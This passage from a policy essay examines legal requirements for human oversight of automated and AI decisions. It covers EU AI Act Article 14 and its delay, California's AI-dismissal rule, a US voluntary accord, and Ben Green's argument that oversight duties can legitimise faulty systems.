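| The overseer must be able to | Why this is difficult |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | Attention fades when faults are rare |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it |
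| Interpret the output correctly | The system may show too little of what lies behind it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | This takes time, and a manager who accepts the delay |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Staff need to know beforehand when and how |

These requirements are sensible, and better than requiring only a human signature. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. It provides for power, information and judgement, three of the four things that Crootof and colleagues say an overseer needs, but only implies the fourth, which is time.

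Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person in the loop. An overseer who watches and can press a stop button may be enough. The main exception is identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border work is exempt from this rule. An agent that merges ordinary changes to a company's product would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would have little effect on most of the software loops at firms like Vercel and Intercom.

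The EU's duties for high-risk AI don't yet apply to anyone. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July moved them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The European Commission justified the delay partly on the grounds that technical standards were late, and companies need these to know what compliance involves. It also presented the change as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. The delay fits the prediction that governments, like firms, hesitate to bear costs that their rivals avoid, though unfinished standards would have been a problem in any case.

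By contrast, California's 2026 ban on dismissals decided by AI alone requires a person to take part in the decision. The word "alone" is a problem because a person can take part without checking much. A manager could approve 60 dismissals recommended by software in an hour, spending one minute on each. The manager's review protects workers only if the manager has the evidence and the freedom to refuse.

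The US federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, so it lacks the penalty that kept both firms in the two-firm game from dropping review. A company that ignores its auditor may still face embarrassment. If the auditors publish comparable findings, each company could also get some of the evidence about its rivals that conditional promises require.

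### Whether oversight duties can do harm

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can be worse than requiring nothing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, because a person is supposedly in charge, and shift blame for failures from the agencies and vendors who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

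An example shows when the second part of this argument holds. Suppose an office decides 10,000 benefit claims a year and its clerks get 300 wrong. New software would get 1,000 wrong, and a human overseer would catch 80 of those, leaving 920. If the office would have bought the software anyway, a law requiring the overseer prevents 80 wrong decisions a year. If the promise of oversight persuaded legislators to allow the software, the law has led to 620 more wrong decisions a year than the clerks made.

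Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and give evidence that its proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under this rule, Robodebt officials would have had to explain why a yearly income average could establish a fortnightly debt.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that most of the evidence against human overseers comes from badly designed arrangements. People in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment caught more of the AI's mistakes when the design made them think first. A duty also gives people harmed by a wrong decision someone to complain to and a rule to cite in court. If legislators repealed the duty, they might never enact Green's stricter test, and agencies might keep the software and dismiss the overseers. Government bodies also face voters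 and public inquiries, whereas a private company that adopts a closed loop usually has nobody outside it who could demand a justification.

The reply is more convincing where the system will be used anyway than where the overseer's presence is the argument for using it. Evidence that oversight works would satisfy both sides. Before relying on its overseers, an agency could plant known errors among real cases and publish how many the overseers catch. It could give an automatic verifier the same test, and if the verifier did better, a law requiring a human overseer in order to catch errors would be hard to defend.
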